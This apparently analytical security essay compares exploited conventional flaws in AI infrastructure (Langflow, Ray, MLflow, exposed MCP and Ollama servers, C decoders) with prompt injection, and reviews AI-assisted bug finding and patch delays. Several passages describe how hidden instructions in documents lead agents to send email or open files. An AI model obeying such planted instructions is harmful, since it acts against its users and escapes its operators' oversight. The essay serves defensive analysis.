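In August and September 2026, CISA added several flaws in AI tools to its catalogue of exploited flaws. One was in Langflow, a program for building AI applications by connecting blocks on a screen. According to ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Apache Tomcat Vulnerabilities* (2026), the flaw let attackers without a login run code by combining several of the program's functions. Paganini (2026), in *U.S. CISA adds Langflow, Apache Tomcat, and N-able N-central flaws*, gives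 it a severity score of 9.8.

CISA added two more flaws to its catalog that month. Paganini (2026), in *U.S. CISA adds a Ray-Project Ray flaw*, reports one in Ray, which spreads AI work across many computers. Ray's protection against attacks through a web browser was too weak, and NVD's *CVE-2025-62593 Detail* explains that this exposed developers who used Firefox or Safari. Paganini (2026), in *U.S. CISA adds an MLflow flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog*, describes the other, a request-forgery flaw in MLflow, which manages machine learning projects.

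The table sorts these and other real cases by how the attacker got in:

| Entry point | Target | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missing authentication | AI servers left open to the internet | Criminals use the servers and resell their computing power |
| Missing authentication and code injection | Langflow (CVE-2026-33017 and CVE-2026-9198) | CISA confirmed attacks on flaws that let strangers run code |
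| Weak protection against browser attacks | Ray (CVE-2025-62593) | CISA confirmed attacks on a flaw that let outsiders run code |
| Request forgery | MLflow (CVE-2026-64849) | CISA confirmed attacks on a flaw that let strangers send requests from the server |
| Code injection | Ultralytics, a computer vision package | Attackers published versions that secretly mined cryptocurrency |
| Deserialization | People who load pickled models | Uploaders hid code in models on Hugging Face, some of it able to steal passwords |
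| Memory safety, in a parser | Google Chrome, through libwebp (CVE-2023-4863) | Attackers exploited the flaw before Google fixed it |
| No software flaw | People who downloaded Open-OSS/privacy-filter from Hugging Face | The repository held a password-stealing program that victims had to run themselves |

The libwebp flaw, which also required new releases of Pillow and OpenCV's package in 2023, shows that criminals or spies will exploit an image decoder when the target is valuable enough, but the known target was a web browser. None of the cases in the table is a confirmed attack on an image decoder, tokenizer or GGUF reader inside an AI service. The table isn't complete, so such attacks may well have happened.

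None of these cases began with a prompt injection. That offers little reassurance about prompt injection, because half of the rows come from CVE records, and CISA adds a flaw to its catalogue only if it has a CVE number. Prompt injections often don't get one.

Attackers used a conventional injection flaw to publish malicious versions of the Ultralytics package. Developers of programs that depended on it, including the image generator ComfyUI, found cryptocurrency miners running in their own software. According to Nguyen and colleagues, developers worked out what had happened largely in public discussions, one of which drew more than 150 responses. People notice mining because it uses so much processor time, but a program that copied passwords might have gone undetected for longer.

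The security company VulnCheck has the most detailed account of what attackers do after they get in. It runs decoys, which are real vulnerable servers set up to attract attacks. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that intruders entered the decoys through two other Langflow flaws and then searched for credentials, probably for services such as OpenAI and Claude. They also installed cryptocurrency miners and tried to reach other machines. These aims are fairly ordinary, though AI tools are a good place to find keys for expensive AI services.

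Neither of those two flaws was in CISA's catalogue when Garrity wrote. Of the 61 newly exploited flaws that attackers tried on VulnCheck's decoys in the first half of 2026, the catalogue contained only 12, or about 20%. BetaNews' *KEV catalog missing 88 percent of exploits* reports that another company, Miggo Security, found a similar gap for open-source software. Both companies sell products that help customers decide which flaws to fix, so they benefit from showing that the free catalogue is incomplete. Still, VulnCheck's evidence comes from attacks it observed itself.

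VulnCheck's own list is longer. It added 495 exploited flaws in those six months, of which 28 were in AI systems:

28 / 495 ≈ 5.7%

A third of the 495 exploited flaws were in software for managing websites. AI products were a small part of what attackers exploited, though Garrity says their number was rising.

Expel's *The AI CVE exploitation evidence story* reports evidence of exploitation for 4.2% of more than 1,250 AI vulnerabilities. The security company counts public demonstration code and predictions that attackers will use a flaw as evidence, so the share used in real attacks is probably lower. The more useful finding is that all six Langflow flaws Expel examined involved a function that ran code or a workflow without properly checking who was asking or what they were allowed to do.

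On 2 September, CISA added flaws in more AI tools to its list of exploited flaws. eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) lists LiteLLM, the workflow automation tool Kestra, and Starlette, a Python package for building web services. Three teams had broken into LiteLLM at Pwn2Own less than four months earlier, so both researchers and criminals were interested in it. Nobody attacked Langflow in the contest, although it has the most exploited flaws of any AI tool in Expel's list.

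### How many servers are open

Attackers can exploit a missing login check only if they can reach the server. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that in September 2026 researchers at Mysterium VPN found 36,769 AI endpoints exposed to the internet, only 2% of which had an HTTP authentication gate. Mysterium sells a service for private connections, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. The 2% figure may also overstate the danger, because some programs without an HTTP gate ask for a password or key on their own page.

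Other scans looked for particular software:

| Date | Who counted | What they found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| September 2025 | Cisco Talos, a security research group | About 1,100 Ollama servers, roughly 20% of them hosting models open to unauthorised use |
| May 2026 | Censys, which maps the internet | 12,520 MCP servers at 8,758 addresses |
| September 2026 | Mysterium VPN | 36,769 AI endpoints of various kinds |

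The Talos figures come from Tailscale's *Finding 1,000 exposed AI servers took researchers 10 minutes* (2025) and the Censys count from Backlist's *Censys found 12,520 exposed MCP servers* (2026). Each group searched for different software in a different way, so the rise in the numbers doesn't show a trend. Censys found about 1.4 servers for every address, so the number of organisations exposed is smaller than the number of servers. Scans like these may also count decoys such as VulnCheck's.

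MCP servers exposed to the internet are a particular concern for agents. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* explains that the protocol doesn't require a login, because its designers generally intended the servers to run on a local machine or a trusted network. Some of them can read files, query databases or run commands. If such a server is exposed, an outsider can call its tools directly and get what a successful prompt injection would have provided. Training the model can't prevent this, because the attack bypasses the model.

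Criminals already look for open servers. MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that republishes news, carries a report on a network that Pillar Security calls Operation Bizarre Bazaar. Its members search for AI servers that require no password, use their computing power and sell it to others. Of the exposed systems the report covers, 56% are on home internet connections. Many of those probably hold no company secrets, but their owners still pay for the electricity, and outsiders can use the owners' internet addresses to conceal where their traffic comes from.

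Other flaws are also easier to exploit on a server that anyone can reach. Bleeding Llama, for example, lets an attacker read an Ollama server's memory without logging in. These scans can't measure how exposed decoders are, because they miss servers that open customers' uploads on private networks.

### Attacks that leave no record

Advisories, contests and attack reports all depend on where people look. Bounties influence where researchers look, and the LiLCVE collection started from Huntr's list of AI projects eligible for rewards. Projects' rules also differ, and pypdf and Apache Tika treated similar crashes differently. A product with more advisories may have more flaws, more researchers examining it or a stricter policy on what to report.

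Attack reports are similarly biased towards attacks that are easy to see. VulnCheck's decoys catch people who scan the internet and try known attacks on every server they find. An intruder who sends a prepared picture to one chosen company would never reach a decoy. The attack may also look like normal use, as with the libheif flaw that leaked a server's memory through converted pictures. Even failed attempts can go unnoticed, as most of Hacktron's crashes apparently did.

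The effect on the record could be large. Suppose criminals carried out 100 attacks through open servers and 100 through decoders, and victims detected and reported 40% of the first group but only 4% of the second:

100 × 0.40 = 40 reported attacks through open servers

100 × 0.04 = 4 reported attacks through decoders

A reader of the reports would conclude that attackers targeted open servers ten times as often, although the real numbers were equal. Nobody has measured the true detection rates, so they could differ by more or less than a factor of ten.

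Some of the difference is probably real, though. A criminal who wants computing power for cryptocurrency mining can take it from a Langflow server that runs code sent by anyone, and has no reason to spend weeks on a memory exploit. The reports are likely to be a good guide to this kind of opportunistic crime. They are much weaker evidence about spies and other patient intruders, who gain more from a method that nobody notices.

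Prompt injection is hard to detect for a different reason. The agent uses its own account and permitted tools, so its logs may show only that it sent an email or opened a file. To identify the attack, someone has to find the hidden instruction and connect it to that action, but the document that contained it may be gone by then.

Recent flaws also take time to appear in attack reports. For the flaws that VulnCheck added in the first half of 2026, the median time from CVE publication to evidence of exploitation was 80 days. The llama.cpp flaw disclosed on 26 November had been public for only nine days by 5 December, so the lack of reported attacks on it means very little yet.

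## Whether the flaws can be repaired faster than they are found

Part of the case for putting model behaviour first is that developers can fix a conventional flaw for good. This claim is easier to defend for one missing length check than for all the software that handles an agent's input. Rewriting software in a memory-safe language comes closest to a permanent repair. AI tools found flaws in the remaining C and C++ code much faster in 2026 than maintainers could fix them.

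### Rewriting the code

Google's Android team has the best long-term figures. Vander Stoep reports in *Rust in Android* (2025) that memory-safety flaws made up more than 70% of Android's vulnerabilities from 2019 to 2021 and fell below 20% for the first time in 2025. The number of these flaws also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 about five years later (The Hacker News, 2025), so the drop in share was not simply due to other flaws becoming more common.

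Google did this mostly by writing new code in Rust, while much of the old C and C++ stayed in place. Android now has about 5 million lines of Rust, in which Google has found one potential memory-safety flaw:

1 flaw / 5 million lines = 0.2 flaws per million lines

The historical rate for Android's C and C++ is about 1,000 flaws per million lines. The one flaw found in the newer code is a small basis for an estimate, and people have had less time to search that code. But even if it contained nine more, its rate would be only 2 per million lines, 500 times lower than for C and C++.

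That one flaw was in CrabbyAVIF, a decoder for AVIF images. Rust lets programmers mark code as "unsafe" when it needs to do something the language can't check, and about 4% of Android's Rust is marked this way. A mistake in one of these sections let CrabbyAVIF write past the end of a buffer. Google fixed it before releasing the code. Android's memory allocator would also have stopped an attack, because it surrounds the large blocks of memory it gives programs with guard pages, which crash any program that writes into them.

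Android's developers spent about 25% less time reviewing Rust changes than C++ ones, and had to undo medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often, which weakens the usual objection that changing languages costs too much. These figures are for new code. Replacing a library that already works, such as FFmpeg, would cost far more than writing the next feature in Rust.

Browser developers have nevertheless replaced some old parsers, including Chromium's parsers for PNG images, web fonts and JSON, according to Vander Stoep. *Rust PNG crate gets even faster, used by GNOME and Chromium* (Shnatsel, 2026) reports that the new PNG decoder has been the default on every platform since August 2025, and calls it the fastest in the world. For JPEG XL, a newer image format, *JPEG XL Decoding Support using jxl-rs* (Januschka, 2025) proposed that Chromium start with a decoder written entirely in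 Rust.

Much less of the software that prepares input for AI models has changed:

| Kind of input | Examples in memory-safe languages | Examples in C or C++ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pictures | Chromium's PNG decoder | The libraries inside Pillow, OpenCV, libheif |
| Video and sound | None of the usual tools | FFmpeg |
| Documents | pypdf, pdfminer.six, Apache Tika | PDFium, Poppler, MuPDF |
| Text | Hugging Face Tokenizers | SentencePiece, llama.cpp |
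| Model files | safetensors | llama.cpp's GGUF reader |

Nobody has published what share of AI services use each decoder. Chromium's new decoder doesn't protect a server that opens PNG files with Pillow, though it may help protect an agent that browses the web. If the agent views a page by taking a screenshot, Chromium decodes the untrusted images on the page and Pillow opens only the screenshot. But if the agent downloads an image and passes it on, Pillow's C libraries have to open the original file.

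Even a complete rewrite would leave flaws that don't involve memory corruption, such as pypdf's endless loops and Tika's external entities.

### What AI tools have found

AI-assisted searches have focused on code that nobody has rewritten. In August 2025 Google announced the first 20 flaws found by Big Sleep, its AI vulnerability finder, and Dataconomy (2025) reports that most were in software such as FFmpeg and ImageMagick. FFmpeg has about 1.5 million lines of C, and people had already spent two decades testing it. HEAL Security reports that Big Sleep found 13 flaws in it and that Depthfirst, a security company, later found 21 more for about $1,000.

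Another company, AISLE, then reported 21 issues in FFmpeg, six of which received CVE numbers. It separately announced six more flaws, all rated high or critical, three of which had been in the code for at least nine years. These companies sell security tools and benefit from large totals, but anyone can check the CVE records and the fixes.

The overlap between searches can indicate how many flaws remain. Suppose two teams search the same decoder independently and each finds 20 flaws. If 10 are on both lists, each team has found about half of what the other found, so a rough estimate of the total is

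20 × 20 / 10 = 40 flaws

If only one flaw is on both lists, the estimate rises to 400. Nobody can do this calculation properly for FFmpeg, because later teams searched after its developers had fixed many of the earlier findings. Similar tools also tend to find the same flaws, which would make the estimate too low. But successive searches kept finding new flaws, so FFmpeg evidently still had more.

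The largest published count covers open-source software in general. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects and knew of fixes for 629 of the flaws. Its Claude models produced 37,966 candidate flaws. Outside security firms reviewed 6,376 of these and judged 94.2% to be real. That rate may not hold for the rest, because Anthropic gave priority to the most serious candidates.

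Twelve of the published CVE records are for LibreOffice, an office suite, and several of those flaws are in its code for reading PDFs and Microsoft Office files. Others are for the image software ImageMagick, libvips and OpenEXR. There are also three flaws in ClamAV, an antivirus program that has to open suspicious files to inspect them, and an out-of-bounds write in Firecracker, Amazon's isolation system. Operators who rely on isolation to contain a flawed decoder therefore have to keep the isolation software up to date too.

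A second large effort, described in Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026), pairs OpenAI's models with security engineers who check the findings and help write fixes. Trail of Bits' *Issues found* lists 2,036 potential bugs in 70 codebases so far. Maintainers have accepted fixes for 466 of them, and fixes for another 213 are awaiting approval. Many of the entries concern how vLLM handles images, video and audio, and most of those describe requests that use up memory or time.

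| Count | Flaws reported | Fixed | Share fixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, serious flaws only, May 2026 | 530 | 75 | 14% |
| Anthropic, all flaws, November 2026 | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |
| Patch the Planet, running total | 2,036 | 466 | 23% |

The low shares have some harmless explanations. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) pointed out in May that many reports were still recent and that maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. But it also acknowledged a shortage of people to do the work. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. The November share includes minor flaws, which maintainers may reasonably leave for later, so it doesn't show that repairs of serious flaws have stalled.

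The security writer Bruce Schneier was more suspicious. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he complained that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures it would not explain. Anthropic partly addresses this by publishing a hash of each finding on its dashboard, so that people can check the details against the hash once Anthropic releases them.

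Companies that own the code they search have moved faster. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Anthropic's model. Anthropic also reports that business customers used another of its models to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. It attributes the speed mainly to the fact that these customers were working on their own code.

Repair time depends on more than ownership. Google's Project Zero team looks for flaws in other organisations' products, and its *Reporting Transparency* records how long each took to fix. In 2026 the developers of FreeType, an open-source font library, fixed each of four reported flaws within four days, and libheif's developers fixed one in 20 days. Apple took 20 to 62 days to fix flaws in its image decoders, and Samsung took 75 to 77. The two companies' fixes fall on only a few dates, so they probably waited for scheduled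 updates.

On 3 November, Project Zero had 44 open reports whose deadlines had not passed. Of these, 33 concerned Apple's or Samsung's image software and six concerned video decoders. Project Zero doesn't state how many of the flaws its researchers found with AI. Its choice of targets may partly explain this concentration, but experts clearly still expect to find flaws in media code.

### Who does the repairs

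Most of the libraries that open files for AI services lack the backing of a company the size of Apple. In August 2025, an FFmpeg developer counted 17 open vulnerabilities reported by Google's automated testing service and wrote that the continuous stream of reports had helped delay FFmpeg's next major release (Michael, 2025, *fuzzer and security issues*).

Later that year, FFmpeg's maintainers publicly criticised Google over a Big Sleep report on a decoder for the video in a 1995 computer game. It's FOSS's *FFmpeg Calls Google's AI Bug Reports "CVE Slop"* describes their complaint that a very rich company was searching volunteers' code for flaws without supplying fixes. The complaint is fair, but the format's age doesn't make the flaw harmless, because the sender chooses a file's format. An operator can avoid both problems by leaving obscure decoders out of a server's copy of FFmpeg.

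AI-generated bug reports have become more useful but, in some ways, more work to handle. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer program curl, which has billions of installations, stopped paying rewards for bug reports in February 2026 because so many were machine-written and described functions and crashes that didn't exist. By October, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) described reports that were mostly accurate but arrived in large numbers and rarely included a fix. Each report takes him hours or days to assess, and the better ones take longer, though the fix is usually quick. Many turn out to be ordinary bugs or duplicates from people running the same tools.

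A Linux Foundation survey found that poor AI-generated contributions hit large open-source projects hardest, and that those projects' maintainers named burnout as their main concern (Zorz, 2026, *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*). OpenSSF's *The AI Security Gap Hiding in Software Maintenance* (2026) reports that AI coding tools also add to the backlog of unresolved security problems and to the work of keeping components up to date.

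The companies behind the AI tools have started to do more of the checking themselves. In a pilot by GitHub and Microsoft, staff reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 private reports for six projects (Wolf and Cochran, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, 2026). Google's free testing service, OSS-Fuzz, now sends patches written by an AI agent, CodeMender, with its reports of memory-safety flaws in C and C++. Kilian and Ingram explain in *From Finding to Fixing* (2026) that the service tests each patch, has a Google engineer review it during the trial period, and sends nothing to projects that refuse AI-written code. CodeMender had contributed 72 security fixes by October 2025, according to Google DeepMind (2025).

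Automatic patches still need careful review. The coding agents that Ma and colleagues tested repaired only about 37% of ordinary flaws in software built around language models, although newer agents may do better. Human maintainers have also released incomplete fixes, including for pdfminer.six, libheif and llama.cpp's GGUF reader.

AI companies pay for some of this work. In March 2026 Google, Amazon, Anthropic, OpenAI, and Microsoft with its subsidiary GitHub together pledged $12.5 million for open-source security, according to Kotsovinos and Flynn (2026), in *Our latest investment in open source security for the AI era*. Divided equally among the 680 projects to which Anthropic has reported flaws, it would come to

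$12.5 million / 680 ≈ $18,400 per project

That would pay a programmer for a few months at most. The donors won't divide the money this way, and they also contribute free tools and engineers' time. But many projects need someone to review reports every year, and *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports a warning that many lack reliable funding for upkeep.

### From a fix to the copy that runs

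When maintainers fix a flaw, they change the original project's code. A server that prepares input for a model usually runs a copy that has passed through several other hands, and each of them can hold up the fix:

| Where the copy comes from | What has to happen | Example of a delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original project | Developers label the change as a security fix so that others know to copy it | libheif's developers changed vulnerable code without doing so |
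| Linux distribution | Package maintainers copy the fix into an older version | Debian lacked libheif fixes at the time of the OpenAI forum attack |
| Python wheel | The package's developers build a new wheel with the corrected library inside | Pillow and OpenCV's package needed new releases after the 2023 libwebp flaw |
| Container image | The operator rebuilds the image or downloads a new one | Updating Discourse from its web page could leave the old libheif in place |

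The delays add up because a company may have to wait for the Linux distribution to release a fix, then for a supplier to rebuild its container image, and then for its own staff to test and install the result. Even different releases of one distribution can receive a fix separately. Ubuntu fixed several FFmpeg flaws in one notice and extended the fixes to version 26.04 in a second, *usn-8716-2* (2026).

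The fix is public, and it shows attackers where the flaw was. Security researcher Roi Nisimi looks for what he calls backport gaps, where a fix exists in a project's current code but not in the versions people have installed. Bressers (2026) writes in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* that finding these gaps used to be very hard and is now very easy. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's related argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack. Keeping the details secret until users have updated therefore protects them less than it used to.

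Hacktron reports that frontier models cut the time from its first probe of a target to running code there to roughly one to three days. The figure comes from a skilled team that had studied image decoders for months, so an ordinary criminal would probably need longer. But the delays in delivering fixes leave plenty of room. The fix for CVE-2026-32882 in libheif became public on 19 May 2026, and Debian's update followed on 8 August, 81 days later. An attacker who started on the first of those dates and took three days would have had

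81 − 3 = 78 days

to use the result against systems that relied on Debian's package. Halving the time that libheif's developers need to write a fix would not have shortened this period at all.

### Attackers with the same tools

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on 24 November 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers were combining widely available hacking programs with cheap open models or illegally resold access to better ones. AI made the attackers faster and more persistent and cut their costs. None of the weaknesses they exploited was new, and the agency judged that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

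This supports the NCSC's usual advice but provides little evidence about decoders. The agency's examples of what attackers can now find in minutes are a forgotten key and an unprotected programming interface. It also describes the hacking programs as noisy and easy to detect, so its evidence probably covers patient intruders less well, as VulnCheck's decoys do.

Earlier in November the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said the Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month. Experts had not yet observed a matching rise in exploitation, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). That is consistent with the later report, because criminals can attack more often without using the newly found flaws. It also suggests that defenders have had some time to install fixes, though perhaps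 not much.

On 1 December the agency described a further "significant step up in cyber capability" after two models solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the agency now wants organisations to expose less to the internet and install patches within hours. A company can't patch a library before a corrected package exists, but it can turn off the affected format or isolate the decoder, as Vercel and Discourse did.

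### How the two risks change over time

The best argument that conventional flaws are the more temporary problem rests on the Android figures. Once developers replace a C decoder with one in safe Rust, nearly all its memory-safety flaws disappear, including those nobody had found, and attackers can't bring them back by trying harder. AI searches should also find fewer flaws as maintainers fix the old ones, especially if developers run the same searches on new code before releasing it. Anthropic expects this to make software far safer eventually, but describes the present as a risky period in which people find flaws quickly and patch them slowly.

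No comparable step exists for prompt injection, and progress against it can reverse when a new model replaces an old one.

Improvements to a model can reach users much faster than fixes to conventional software. When Anthropic or OpenAI replaces a model it hosts, customers can use the new one without waiting for a Linux distribution or rebuilding a container. Opus 5, which did much better in Anthropic's browser tests, came out two months after Opus 4.8, while Debian took longer than that to deliver one libheif update. This advantage is smaller for companies that run open models on their own servers, since they have to install each new version themselves.

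Old code doesn't necessarily get safer with age, since newer versions of both libheif and llama.cpp introduced serious flaws. If programmers, with help from AI, add C and C++ code faster than maintainers can check it, the number of conventional flaws may not shrink for years. An operator who needs FFmpeg today has to assume it contains flaws that someone else may find first. David C similarly advises developers to assume that a model will sometimes follow the wrong instructions.
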